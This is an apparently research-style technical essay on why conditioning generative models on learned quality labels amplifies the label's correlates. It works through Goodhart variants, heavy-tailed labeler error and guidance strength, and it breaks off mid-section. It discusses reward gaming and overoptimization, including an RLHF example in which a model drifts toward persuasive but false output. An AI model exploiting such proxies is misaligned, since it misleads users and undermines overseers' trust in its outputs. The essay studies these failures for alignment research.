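# Why conditioning on a learned quality label amplifies the label's most predictive correlates

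## Quality labels, labelers and conditional generation

A generative model learns to produce text, images or other outputs that resemble its training data. If the data vary in quality, the model will produce poor outputs roughly as often as they appear in the data. A common remedy is to attach a quality label to each example (a rating, a predicted score, a tag), train the model to generate outputs that match their labels, and then ask for outputs with a high label. Engineers call this conditioning on the label. It improves quality to the extent that high labels correlate with good work. But high labels also correlate with other features of the examples, and the model will reproduce the ones it has learned to associate with them.

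In a simple example, a labeler rates a collection of essays from 1 to 10. The labeler may be a person or a learned model, either a classifier or a score predictor. True quality here means how well an essay argues, which is what the user wants. The labeler responds to argument but also to polish, such as smooth transitions and a confident vocabulary, so the rating is a noisy measurement of true quality, and polish is one of the rating's correlates. A developer puts each rating in front of its essay and trains a language model on the combined text by ordinary next-word prediction, so the model's predictions come to depend on the rating. A user then types "10" and gets an essay like those rated 10, although training did not separate the features that justified the rating from those that merely accompanied it. The user then types "12" in the hope of an even better essay, though no essay in the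 training data had that rating.

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade training documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, and give each an overall score from 1 to 5. They converted the score into one of five text labels, from "low" to "high", put the label before the document, and trained on the result. The grades track style. A correct and concise lesson on converse and contrapositive statements received a 3 overall, partly because it lacked "stylistic engagement", while a lesson on testing whether dogs outweigh cats received a 5 and was praised for its professional tone. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues concede that the rubric "likely conflates conventionality with quality" for computer code, since boilerplate received higher ratings.

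*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways a learned score can reward text for something other than quality: noise in the annotations creates a chance association, the data contain a real association that has no bearing on quality, or the generator produces text unlike anything the scorer saw in training. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained to raise its score, but a labeler with these faults also affects a model conditioned on its labels. Length is a plausible example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A scorer may then learn to reward length, and selecting on its score yields longer answers that are no better.

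### Why anyone conditions on quality

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of the text that would appear under given circumstances. Such a predictor outputs likely text, which can be much worse than the best it could produce. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), it continued with a statement that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organization, the continuation at least purported to offer one. Conditioning on circumstances in which people produce better work seemed to improve the model's output.

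The same paper notes a limit of the method, which is that one can condition a predictor only on observations, never directly on facts. "The labeler gave this essay a 10" is an observation, and how well it supports the fact "this essay is excellent" depends on how reliable the labeler is. A good predictor infers the most likely causes of the observation, and those causes can change. Hubinger and colleagues compare an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990, most likely played by exceptional humans, with one in 2022, almost certainly played by a machine. A very high essay rating also has more than one possible cause. Hubinger and colleagues warn that conditioning on very improbable observations may lead the predictor to infer strange explanations and therefore produce strange outputs.

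Another, more practical motive is that filtering out bad examples throws away data from which a model could learn. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the bad text and marked each sentence or line of code "good" or "bad" according to whether its score passed a threshold. At generation time, they conditioned their 124-million-parameter models on the "good" marker. Cui and colleagues have since applied labels to models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters. When they trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch with labels on only the mathematics and code documents, the average over eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7.

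### Exact conditioning

Let $x$ be an output, $y$ its label and $t$ the target value, that is, the label the user requests. The base distribution $p(x)$ gives the probability of each output when the user requests no label. Bayes' rule then fixes what a perfect response to the request would be:

$$p(x \mid y=t) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y=t \mid x)}{p(y=t)}$$

Exact conditioning multiplies each output's base probability by the chance that the labeler would give that output the label $t$, then divides by the overall frequency of $t$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The formula has no term for true quality, which affects the result only through its effect on the labeler.

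Some invented numbers show the consequence. Of 1,000 base essays, let 200 argue well and 200 be polished, independently, so that 40 do both, 160 only argue well, 160 are only polished and 640 are neither. Let the labeler give a 10 to half of the essays with both traits, to 5% of those that only argue well, to 20% of those that are only polished, and to none of the rest. The 10s then number 20, 8 and 32 in the three groups, 60 in all. Among them 87% are polished and 47% argue well, against 20% for each trait in the base distribution. The request has improved the argument a good deal and the polish a good deal more. (For ratings on a continuous scale, a formula for the conditional mean does the same bookkeeping.)

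### Methods of conditioning

The simplest method is to place the label before the text, so that the model learns $p(x \mid y)$ directly, at least for labels that occur often enough. If the label comes after the text, the model learns to predict the label from the text, which amounts to learning the labeler's $p(y \mid x)$. *Beyond URLs* (2025), a study of pretraining with metadata, trained a language model this way by appending the quality score to the document.

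A decision transformer, introduced in 2021 for control tasks such as games, applies the same idea to actions. Its training sequences interleave states and actions with the total reward still to come, and at run time the user sets that total to a target value. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, brought numerical targets to chat models. They started with pairs of responses that a judge had scored and made two training examples from each pair, one in which the instruction asks for the higher score and the better response is preferred, and one in which it asks for the lower score and the worse response is preferred. The model learns to produce responses that match a requested score, and at run time they request the maximum, 10.

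Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in many small steps, allow a different approach. At each step the sampler follows the gradient of the log-probability, the direction in which the partly cleaned image $x_s$ becomes more probable. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule turns the product into a sum, and the denominator drops out because it does not depend on the image. Classifier guidance uses this by adding the gradient of a separately trained classifier:

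$$\nabla \log p(x_s) + \gamma\,\nabla \log p(y=t \mid x_s)$$

The guidance strength $\gamma$ multiplies the label's influence, and $\gamma = 1$ aims at exact conditioning. Classifier-free guidance dispenses with the classifier. One network learns to predict both with and without the label, and the difference between its two predictions stands in for the classifier's gradient:

$$\nabla \log p(x_s) + \gamma\,\big[\nabla \log p(x_s \mid y=t) - \nabla \log p(x_s)\big]$$

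At $\gamma = 1$, this is the conditional prediction. Above 1, the sampler extrapolates past the conditional prediction, away from the unconditional one. We can apply the same operation to a language model's next-word log-probabilities, so the essay writer could use a $\gamma$ too.

Best-of-n selection needs no special training. The user draws $n$ essays from the base model, has the labeler score them and keeps the highest-scoring one, so the result is always an essay that the base model can write. Keeping only essays that receive a 10 would sample from the exact conditional distribution, but it would take about 17 draws per essay with the numbers above. Best-of-n approximates this with a fixed number of draws. With continuous scores, the winner scores higher than a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the base distribution on average, so increasing $n$ resembles requesting a rarer label.

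### Three ways to push harder

A user who wants an unusually good essay can request a rarer label value, request a value beyond any in the data, or raise $\gamma$. These are different operations and can fail in different ways, though people describe all three as asking for higher quality.

When the requested score rises from 8 to 10, Bayes' rule still defines the correct distribution of text, which depends on the labeler's habits. But the model estimates that distribution less accurately, because few examples carry the top label. How rare the top label is depends on the design. For small fine-tuning sets, Cui and colleagues tried a variant that cut the scores at fixed percentiles, so "high" covered the top 15% of documents and was not very rare. *Beyond URLs* compared a rounded quality score with a finer one, the raw score multiplied by ten, which leaves fewer documents at each value.

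Bayes' rule doesn't apply when a model is asked for a 12. No essay has a 12, so $p(y=12)$ is zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the output depends entirely on how the network extrapolates. It might treat a 12 as a 10, continue whatever trend ran from 8 to 10, or produce nonsense. Word labels that stop at "high" avoid this problem because there is no higher label to request. Zhang and colleagues rely on extrapolation being useful. In an illustration where the data hold one response scored 9 and one scored 8, they argue that a conditioned model can more easily generalize to a 10 from features it extracted at 8 and 9. That is a reasonable hope, but the features that separate 9s from 8s may be features of polish, in which case extrapolating would produce more polish.

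Raising $\gamma$ leaves the requested label at 10 and changes how much it counts. The usual idealization is the tilted distribution,

$$p_\gamma(x) \propto p(x)\,p(y=t \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

which real guided samplers match only imperfectly when $\gamma$ exceeds 1. In the essay example, $\gamma = 2$ raises the polished share from 87% to 98% and the well-argued share from 47% to 62%. Both go on rising towards 100%, because essays with both traits have the best chance of a 10. Suppose instead that dense argument put the labeler off, so that polished but thin essays had the best chance. A large enough $\gamma$ would then drive good argument out altogether. Everything turns on where the labeler's probability peaks, a fact about the labeler that a modest request may never bring to light.

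### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law concerns measures that stop working once people act on them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Two of the paper's four variants require only selection on the proxy, with no adversary and no intervention on the proxy's causes, and these two are the most directly relevant to conditioning.

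Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, or $y = q + \varepsilon$, where $q$ is true quality. An essay with a very high $y$ probably has both a high $q$ and a high $\varepsilon$, so its quality will be lower than its rating. On average, it will still be better than an essay with a lower rating. They regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

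Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. This can happen for two reasons. The learned relationship may have been only approximately right, with errors too small to notice in the ordinary range but large outside it (model insufficiency). Or the relationship itself may differ at the extremes (change in regime), as when wind exceeds what an anemometer was built for and the instrument reads too low. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and judges the extremal kind harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. If quality labels stop at 10, a request for a 12 always risks extremal Goodhart, while a request for a 10 may or may not.

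Regressional Goodhart can cause declines as well as slow improvement, so extremal Goodhart does not account for every decline. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same additive model with other kinds of noise. Normal noise produces only a very weak effect. But if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top values, even without a change of regime. Ratings that stop at 10 cannot have a long tail, but the unbounded scores of a learned labeler might.

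### The claim at three strengths

The claim under examination is that as a request for quality becomes more extreme, the output exaggerates whatever best predicts the label. It comes in three strengths:

1. The label's correlates grow faster than true quality.
2. True quality stops improving.
3. True quality falls.

Supporting strength 1 requires measuring a correlate and true quality on a common scale, such as standard deviations of the base distribution, and tracking both as the requested quality rises. The invented essays meet this requirement, with polish rising from 20% to 87% and good argument from 20% to 47%, but they don't meet the requirements for the other two strengths. If a labeler's ratings depended mostly on argument, good argument would rise more than polish, and finding that in real systems would count against strength 1.

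Testing strength 2 requires a measure of quality that does not come from the labeler. Korbak and colleagues reported that requesting "good" text cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, but they scored the samples with the same classifier that had supplied the labels. Their result therefore shows that the request improved the classifier's score, but not how much of the improvement a human reader would recognize. If an independent measure stopped improving as the requested quality rose, that would be evidence for strength 2, provided that neither the test nor the model's ability had reached its limit. Continued improvement across the whole range of requests would be evidence against it.

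A decline in quality is easier to see but also easier to misread. If an essay model produces gibberish when asked for a "12", quality has dropped without any correlate being exaggerated. Evidence for strength 3 must therefore show the correlate growing as quality drops, and it applies only to the kind of push that produced the drop. If quality rose steadily up to the strongest request tried, that would count against strength 3 over that range. Cui and colleagues mention that performance on code did not rise steadily with the quality label, and they suspect a mismatch between a general writing rubric and what makes a program good. That fits strength 3, though the case would be firmer if the code written under the top label were also the most conventional.

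## Calculations: what exact conditioning does to each feature

Bayes' rule defines exact conditioning completely. Anyone who specifies a base distribution and a labeler can therefore work out what a request for a high label does to each feature of the output, without training a model. Let $f(x)$ be any feature with a numerical value, such as an essay's length, its polish or its true quality. Multiplying Bayes' rule by $f(x)$, summing over all outputs and subtracting the base average gives

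$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid y=t] - \mathbb{E}[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x),\; p(y=t \mid x)\big)}{p(y=t)}$$

where the covariance runs over the base distribution. A feature rises if outputs with more of it have a better chance of the label, whether or not the feature played any part in earning it. In the invented essay collection, good argument has a covariance of 0.016 with the chance of a 10, and 10s make up 0.06 of the essays. The well-argued share therefore rises by 0.016/0.06, or 27 percentage points. Polish has a covariance of 0.04 and rises by 67 points. The three strengths of the claim differ in how these covariances behave as the target value $t$ goes up.

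### The Gaussian case

Let $f$ now be a list of features, each measured from its base average, and let them follow a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The labeler computes a score $s = a \cdot f + \varepsilon$, where $a$ holds the weight it puts on each feature and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance of the features with the score is then $\Sigma a$, and the variance of the score is $a^\top \Sigma a + \sigma^2$. For jointly Gaussian variables the conditional mean is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so

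$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid s=t] = \frac{\Sigma a}{a^\top \Sigma a + \sigma^2}\; t$$

Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation simplifies this to

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i \mid s=t]}{\mathrm{sd}(f_i)} = \rho_i\,\frac{t}{\mathrm{sd}(s)}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between feature $i$ and the score. Each feature moves by its correlation times the standardized target.

Suppose polish has a correlation of 0.9 with the score and true quality has a correlation of 0.6. Requesting a score two standard deviations above average (+2) yields essays that average +1.8 in polish and +1.2 in quality. Requesting +6 yields averages of +5.4 and +3.6. The gap between polish and quality triples, from 0.6 to 1.8, but their ratio stays at three to two. The spread around these averages is the same for every target, with a standard deviation of 0.44 for polish and 0.8 for quality. At +2, about 7% of the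 essays are still below average in quality, and almost none are below average in polish.

The labeler's weights enter the formula only through the product $\Sigma a$, which also depends on the correlations among the features. Conditioning therefore still shifts a feature with zero weight if that feature tends to accompany one the labeler rewards. For example, a labeler that scores only polish would produce both of the correlations above if polish and quality had a correlation of two-thirds in the base distribution. The user would then get better-argued essays even though the labeler cannot judge arguments.

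Quality reaches only 3.6 when the score is 6, a shortfall known as regressional Goodhart. This result supports strength 1 when some correlate predicts the score better than quality does. If the two correlations were swapped, quality would rise more than polish. The result does not support the stronger forms of the claim, because the relationship is linear and so cannot level off or reverse.

Letting the noise depend on quality doesn't change this as long as everything stays Gaussian. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, take a score equal to quality plus noise, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and a covariance $c$ between the two. Conditioning on scores above a high threshold $t$ gives an average quality of approximately

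$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + c}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + 2c}\; t$$

They assume that quality varies more than the noise, which guarantees a positive slope. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 when quality has variance 1, the noise has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. But quality then falls from the first increase in the target, because the label is a bad one at every target.

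Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation between score and quality among outputs above the threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises, even though average quality keeps climbing, an outcome they call benign. In the essay example, the correlation is 0.6 over all essays but only about 0.1 among those above +6, because the remaining scores bunch together just above the threshold while quality keeps most of its spread. Such a collapse in correlation, which people often take as a sign of Goodhart's law, is compatible with steady improvement and is not evidence for strength 2.

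### Noise with a heavy tail

Quality can level off or fall if the noise produces extreme values more readily than quality does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works out a borderline case in which quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential. Once the threshold passes 1, every output needs some noise to clear it. Raising the threshold further then cuts every output's chance of clearing it by the same factor, because the chance that exponential noise goes a given amount further doesn't depend on how far it has already gone. The mix of qualities among the outputs that clear it therefore stops changing. If the noise averages a tenth of the range of quality, average quality settles at 0.90; if it averages the whole range, average quality settles at 0.58, compared with 0.5 in the base distribution. Any further increase in score comes entirely from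 noise (strength 2).

With heavier tails the gain disappears altogether. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a score $s = q + \varepsilon$, where $q$ is true quality, and condition on $s \geq t$. Their Theorem 5 has four assumptions:

- Quality and noise are independent.
- Quality has a finite mean.
- The noise is subexponential, which means that for two independent draws the ratio $P(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 > x)/P(\varepsilon > x)$ tends to 2. A very large sum then almost always comes from one very large draw. Power-law and log-normal noise both qualify.
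- The tail of quality is sufficiently lighter than that of the noise: $t^p\,P(q>t)/P(\varepsilon>t)$ tends to 0 for some $p > 1$.

Under these conditions

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[q \mid q + \varepsilon \geq t] = \mathbb{E}[q]$$

so the most extreme request gives outputs no better on average than no request. The reason is that a heavy tail is nearly flat far out. The chance that the noise exceeds $t$ hardly differs from the chance that it exceeds $t - q$ for any ordinary value of $q$, so a good essay has scarcely better odds than a poor one. Outputs with moderately high quality and moderately high noise contribute little, because a single huge draw of noise is a likelier way to reach the threshold.

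*On Goodhart's law* plots how average quality approaches its limit when quality is uniform and noise follows a power law. Average quality first rises, then falls sharply back to its base value. For example, if the noise is at least 0.1, with a density proportional to $x^{-3.5}$, selecting the top 11% of outputs by score gives an average quality of 0.90, selecting the top 0.14% gives 0.64, and selecting one output in 110,000 gives 0.52. Across these selections, quality falls while the noise grows, which is strength 3 compared with a modest request, although the result is never worse than the base distribution.

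Kwa and colleagues prove a companion result for thin tails. If $P(\varepsilon > t+1)/P(\varepsilon > t)$ tends to zero, as it does for Gaussian noise, and quality is independent of the noise and has no upper bound, then average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. (Exponential noise, where the ratio is constant, falls between the two theorems.)

Which theorem applies to a real labeler depends on its errors, which are hard to observe without knowing true quality. In 2024 Kwa and colleagues instead examined the scores given by two open reward models (networks trained to predict human preferences), one small and one medium-sized. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 replies from a chat model. The evidence from strings of random tokens was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average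 of 0.33 for ordinary replies, but the chat model would produce that string with a probability of roughly $e^{-1340}$. Thin-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are thin-tailed, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

If the errors are thin-tailed, the heavy-tail theorem cannot explain the declines in quality that other researchers had already seen when they optimized against reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption does not hold.

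### Noise that depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues give a small example in which independence fails. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The labeler's errors are Gaussian with a variance of 4 for essays within one standard deviation of average, and it scores all other essays without error. Its errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, so it would pass many ordinary checks. At a high threshold, though, nearly all the top scores belong to middling essays that the labeler overrated, so average quality eventually stops improving as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting average at 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because essays at the upper edge of the band need the smallest errors to reach the threshold.

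*On Goodhart's law* constructs a worse form of dependence, in which the noise has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality but a thicker tail for worse outputs. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected outputs goes to minus infinity, because selection favors the quality levels with the thickest-tailed noise, which here are the lowest.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's example is easier to follow in numbers. Quality is exponential with an average of 1. For an output of quality $q$, the chance that the noise exceeds $x$ is

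$$\exp\!\big(-q\,[(x/\eta)^{b-1} - 1]\big) \quad \text{for } x \geq \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible noise and $b$ sets the shape of the tail. Poor outputs are thus the likeliest to get a large undeserved bonus. Average quality above a very high threshold $t$ is approximately $(\eta/t)^{b-1}$, so with $\eta = 1$ and $b = 3$, a threshold of 20 leaves an average of about 0.0025. A larger $b$ makes the tail of the noise *lighter*, yet quality falls faster, because a given amount of noise then implies an even poorer output. How the errors attach to quality can matter more than how large they get.

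The 2024 paper calls Goodhart's law strong when score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores, whereas Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only when quality goes to its minimum. The rise and fall under power-law noise is strong by the first definition but weak by the second, although it meets the requirements of strength 3. All of these are existence proofs, with distributions chosen to produce the result. They show that exact conditioning can lower quality, but not how often real labelers err in the required way.

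### A feature that helps up to a point

A more familiar cause of decline needs neither heavy tails nor odd errors. Let $p$ be polish in standard deviations, and let true quality be

$$q = p - p^2/6$$

Polish improves an essay until $p = 3$, then harms it as the prose turns ornate. The labeler's score has a correlation of 0.9 with polish, as before, and keeps rising with polish beyond $p = 3$. Given a standardized target $t$, polish has a mean of $0.9t$ and a variance of 0.19, from which we can calculate the average of $q$. The table shows the resulting quality in standard deviations from its base average.

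| Requested score | Essays scoring at least this | Polish | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 16% | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| +2 | 2.3% | 1.8 | 1.36 |
| +3.3 | 1 in 2,300 | 3.0 | 1.59 |
| +5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 4.5 | 1.23 |
| +6 | 1 in 1 billion | 5.4 | 0.66 |
| +7 | 1 in 780 billion | 6.3 | −0.18 |

The same labeler produces all three strengths as the requested score rises. Up to +2, quality lags behind polish. Around +3.3 it stops improving, and from there it falls until the essays are worse than those the model writes with no request. This is the kind of extremal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant trace to an approximate relationship. Checking ordinary essays would give little warning of the decline, because polish and quality have a correlation of 0.97 over the base distribution. Quality's correlation with the score is 0.88, well above the 0.6 in the Gaussian example, where quality never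 declined, so a higher correlation in the data does not rule out a relationship that curves outside the data's range.

Quality peaks at a score that about one essay in 2,300 reaches. A top label that covers the best 15% of documents, as in one of the designs that Cui and colleagues tried, corresponds to an average score of about +1.6, where quality is still rising. A different curve would move the peak, and the labeler matters as much as the curve. A labeler that marked down ornate prose would give its best scores to essays near $p = 3$.

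### Conditioning against reinforcement learning

In December 2022, users of the AI Alignment Forum debated whether conditioning handles such correlations better than reinforcement learning does. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did not seem worse than prompting or filtering as a way to get useful work from a model. The commenter davidad objected that human raters approve of impressive-looking confabulation more than of "I don't know". He argued that a model trained to predict text preserves some of the natural correlation between looking well reasoned and being well reasoned. Reinforcement learning pushes the model to break that correlation in favor of looks, whereas filtering finished outputs leaves it in place.

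Sam Marks supplied an example, worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. A model has three submodules. A tries to be both true and persuasive, B tries only to be true, and C tries only to be persuasive. Each produces a Gaussian amount of what it aims at ($a$, $b$ and $c$), and the model combines them with weights that sum to 1:

$$T = w_A a + w_B b, \qquad P = w_A a + w_C c$$

Here $T$ is the truth of the output and $P$ its persuasiveness, and the raters can measure only $P$. Conditioning on a persuasiveness of $p$ gives an expected truth that rises linearly in $p$, with slope

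$$\frac{w_A^2\sigma_A^2}{w_A^2\sigma_A^2 + w_C^2\sigma_C^2}$$

This is the Gaussian formula again. If reinforcement learning then tunes the weights but not the submodules, it will put all the weight on A or all of it on C, whichever is more persuasive on average. If C is more persuasive, the output's average truth is zero, far below what filtering would have given.

Marks himself doubted that the example describes real training. He also noted that if C is very persuasive, matching the trained model by filtering would take a number of draws that grows exponentially with the square of C's average. Paul Christiano replied that the result comes from a limit on what the model can represent. Because its weights must sum to 1, the model cannot increase truth and persuasiveness together, so it cannot sample from the conditional distribution.

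Another reply was that RLHF, as people usually practice it, is itself close to conditioning. Training subtracts a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the base distribution. Buck noted, and a commenter posting as LawrenceC spelled out, that the best possible result of such training is

$$p^*(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

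where $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ the size of the penalty. That is a Bayesian update of the base distribution with $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. If the reward is $\log p(y=t \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1$, it is exact conditioning, and a smaller $\beta$ plays the part of a larger guidance strength.

LawrenceC also gave an example where conditioning and a KL penalty produce different results. It has a million normal sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Conditioning on a reward above 99 picks the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 draws. With a KL penalty, he thought it would be very tricky, perhaps impossible, to avoid producing it over and over. The arithmetic supports this. Keeping the adversarial sentence below half of the output requires $\beta$ above about 7,200, and at that setting the best normal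 sentence is only 1.4% likelier than the worst. So no setting both clearly favors good sentences and avoids the adversarial one. But conditioning works here only because the threshold is moderate, since a threshold above 100 would leave only the adversarial sentence.

Kwa and colleagues later found that the outcome of both conditioning and KL-penalized training depends on the tail of the error. When errors make the reward heavy-tailed but quality is not heavy-tailed, there are models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model whose output is no better than the base model's. When errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is unbounded, KL-penalized training raises quality without limit, as conditioning does.

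Erik Jenner attributed the remaining difference to how training changes the model's parameters. If score and quality are correlated Gaussian variables, drawing 1,000 pairs and keeping the one with the highest score will usually give high quality too. With a correlation of 0.6, the selected pair averages +3.2 in score and +1.9 in quality. Training could instead reach the same score by shifting only the average score, which would leave quality unchanged. The outcome depends on which parameters training changes, and Jenner was unsure what RLHF does in practice. Buck thought nobody could predict which method is worse at a given score without further assumptions about the joint distribution of score and quality.

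The commenters disagreed most on how conditioning behaves at the extreme. In davidad's view, some of the most approved answers are also the most useful, so a strong filter need not sacrifice usefulness. Jenner was doubtful, because if the simplest answers look best to raters and also tend to be false, sufficiently strong filtering will select bad ones. Rohin Shah expected conditioning to suffer *more* from extremal problems than reinforcement learning, since conditioning can raise the score only by drawing more extreme outputs, while training can change how the model produces them. The table above fits Jenner's and Shah's worry, since conditioning preserves the correlations of the base distribution, including those that become harmful far from the average.

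### High but ordinary scores

One way to limit exploitation of the raters' biases is to condition on a high score that people still regularly earn. This avoids the outputs that get extraordinary scores because of those biases. Some exploitation remains, and it increases with the requested score.

LawrenceC brought up a 2015 theorem of Taylor's that makes the trade-off exact. A *quantilizer* ranks the outputs of the base distribution by score and samples at random from the top $1/k$ of them. Each output in that top group becomes $k$ times as likely, and every other output gets probability zero. The expected value of any non-negative cost, even one nobody thought of beforehand, is therefore at most $k$ times its base value. Taylor proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of all distributions that meet this bound for every such cost.

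Exact conditioning obeys the same kind of bound. Dividing Bayes' rule by $p(x)$ gives $p(x \mid y=t)/p(x) = p(y=t \mid x)/p(y=t)$, which cannot exceed $1/p(y=t)$. In the essay collection, 6% of essays receive a 10, so requesting a 10 multiplies the probability of any essay by at most 17. If one base essay in a million contains a dangerous falsehood, at most 17 in a million will after the request. LawrenceC's adversarial sentence reaches the bound, since selecting the top 1% raised its frequency a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. At +6, about one essay in a billion qualifies, so the bound is a factor of a billion, which offers no protection. At a moderate target, the bound limits how much more common a flaw can become, but it doesn't guarantee any gain in quality.

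### When the criterion matches the goal

If the label records success at what the user wants, exact conditioning cannot lower the success rate. This result comes from *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), which analyzes methods that collect attempts, keep the successful ones and train a model to imitate them. These methods include decision transformers and fine-tuning on a language model's best answers.

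For a single choice, let $g(x)$ be the chance that output $x$ succeeds. The base success rate is $\mathbb{E}[g]$, and the rate after conditioning on success is $\mathbb{E}[g^2]/\mathbb{E}[g]$, which is never smaller. The relative improvement equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of $g$ to its mean. Essays conditioned on a rating of 10 would receive a 10 on a fresh rating 28% of the time, compared with 6% without conditioning. Russo extends this result to sequences of choices, such as the words of an essay, and shows that the relative improvement at every point is at least as large as the variability at that point, which he calls action-influence.

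Conditioning on success changes little when the options succeed at similar rates. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the base model picks them equally often. Conditioning raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. Russo proves that success conditioning makes the largest improvement, to first order, available within a limit on how far the model may move. Distance is measured by the $\chi^2$ divergence, which heavily penalizes shifts toward outputs that were rare under the base model. Under a fixed $\chi^2$ limit, an option with base probability $\delta$ can rise to a probability of order $\sqrt{\delta}$. Under a KL limit, it can rise to order $1/\log(1/\delta)$. For a one-in-a-million output, these are about 0.001 and 0.07, ignoring constant factors, which is consistent with what happened to LawrenceC's adversarial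 sentence.

The guarantee concerns the criterion used for conditioning, and in the essay collection that criterion is a 10 from the labeler. Russo therefore also treats proxies. At any point, the immediate improvement on the true goal from conditioning on a proxy, relative to conditioning on the goal itself, is

$$\frac{\text{variability of the proxy}}{\text{variability of the goal}} \times \text{correlation between the two}$$

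where each variability is a standard deviation divided by a mean, taken over the model's options. A proxy that discriminates sharply can thus beat the goal itself as a criterion, as long as the correlation holds up. If the correlation turns negative, so does the improvement.

Russo shows both effects with 100 options whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine are volatile, with payoffs that average 0.5 and mostly fall near 0 or 1. The other reliably yields about 0.9. The proxy for success is a payoff above some threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so conditioning picks out the best option and does better than the faithful criterion. At 0.99, the reliable option passes 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%. Conditioning then steers away from the best option, because a payoff that high is a sign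 of luck, and the average payoff drops below the base model's. The label is an exact function of the payoff, so this harm comes from the high threshold rather than from labeling error.

This problem would not arise if each output received the label "good" with a probability equal to its true quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The criterion would then match the goal, and conditioning on "good" could never lower average quality. This would require a labeler whose verdicts track true quality across that scale.

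### Whether a trained network computes the conditional

All these results describe the distribution that Bayes' rule defines, which a network trained on labeled examples only approximates. Russo gives one bound on the effect of this error in text generation. If the network's prediction loss on successful outputs exceeds the minimum by $\Delta$, its success rate differs from that of exact conditioning by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$. An excess of 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss) keeps the two rates within 10 percentage points. But $\Delta$ adds up over the whole output. For an essay of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time), an average excess of 0.002 nats per token brings $\Delta$ to 2 and the bound to 1, which is uninformative because two success rates can never differ by more than 1.

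If no training example has a given label value, there is no loss to measure at that value and no bound of this kind. The Gaussian formula gives an answer at +6, but a collection of a million essays would contain about 1,350 above +3, about 32 above +4 and probably none above +5, so +6 would be outside the range of the training labels. The output there depends on how the network extrapolates, which can't be calculated from the exact conditional distribution.

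One reason to expect a network to learn the best predictors more accurately than quality is that essays with a given score vary less in polish (0.44 standard deviations) than in quality (0.8). An average over 32 essays therefore estimates the polish that goes with their scores to within about 0.08 standard deviations, but the quality only to within about 0.14. If the network extrapolates, the trend it has learned best will be the trend in polish.

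## Calculations: what stronger guidance samples from

Exact conditioning corresponds to a guidance strength of $\gamma = 1$. Image generators usually use higher values because images sampled with the label alone tend to be incoherent and stray from the prompt (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024, *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*). At these higher values, guided samplers do not sample from the tilted distribution, and several groups have worked out what they produce instead in simple cases. In some of these cases, the output is much further from the base distribution than the tilted distribution is.

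### One guided step

Training a diffusion model starts by mixing each clean output $x$ with Gaussian noise $\xi$:

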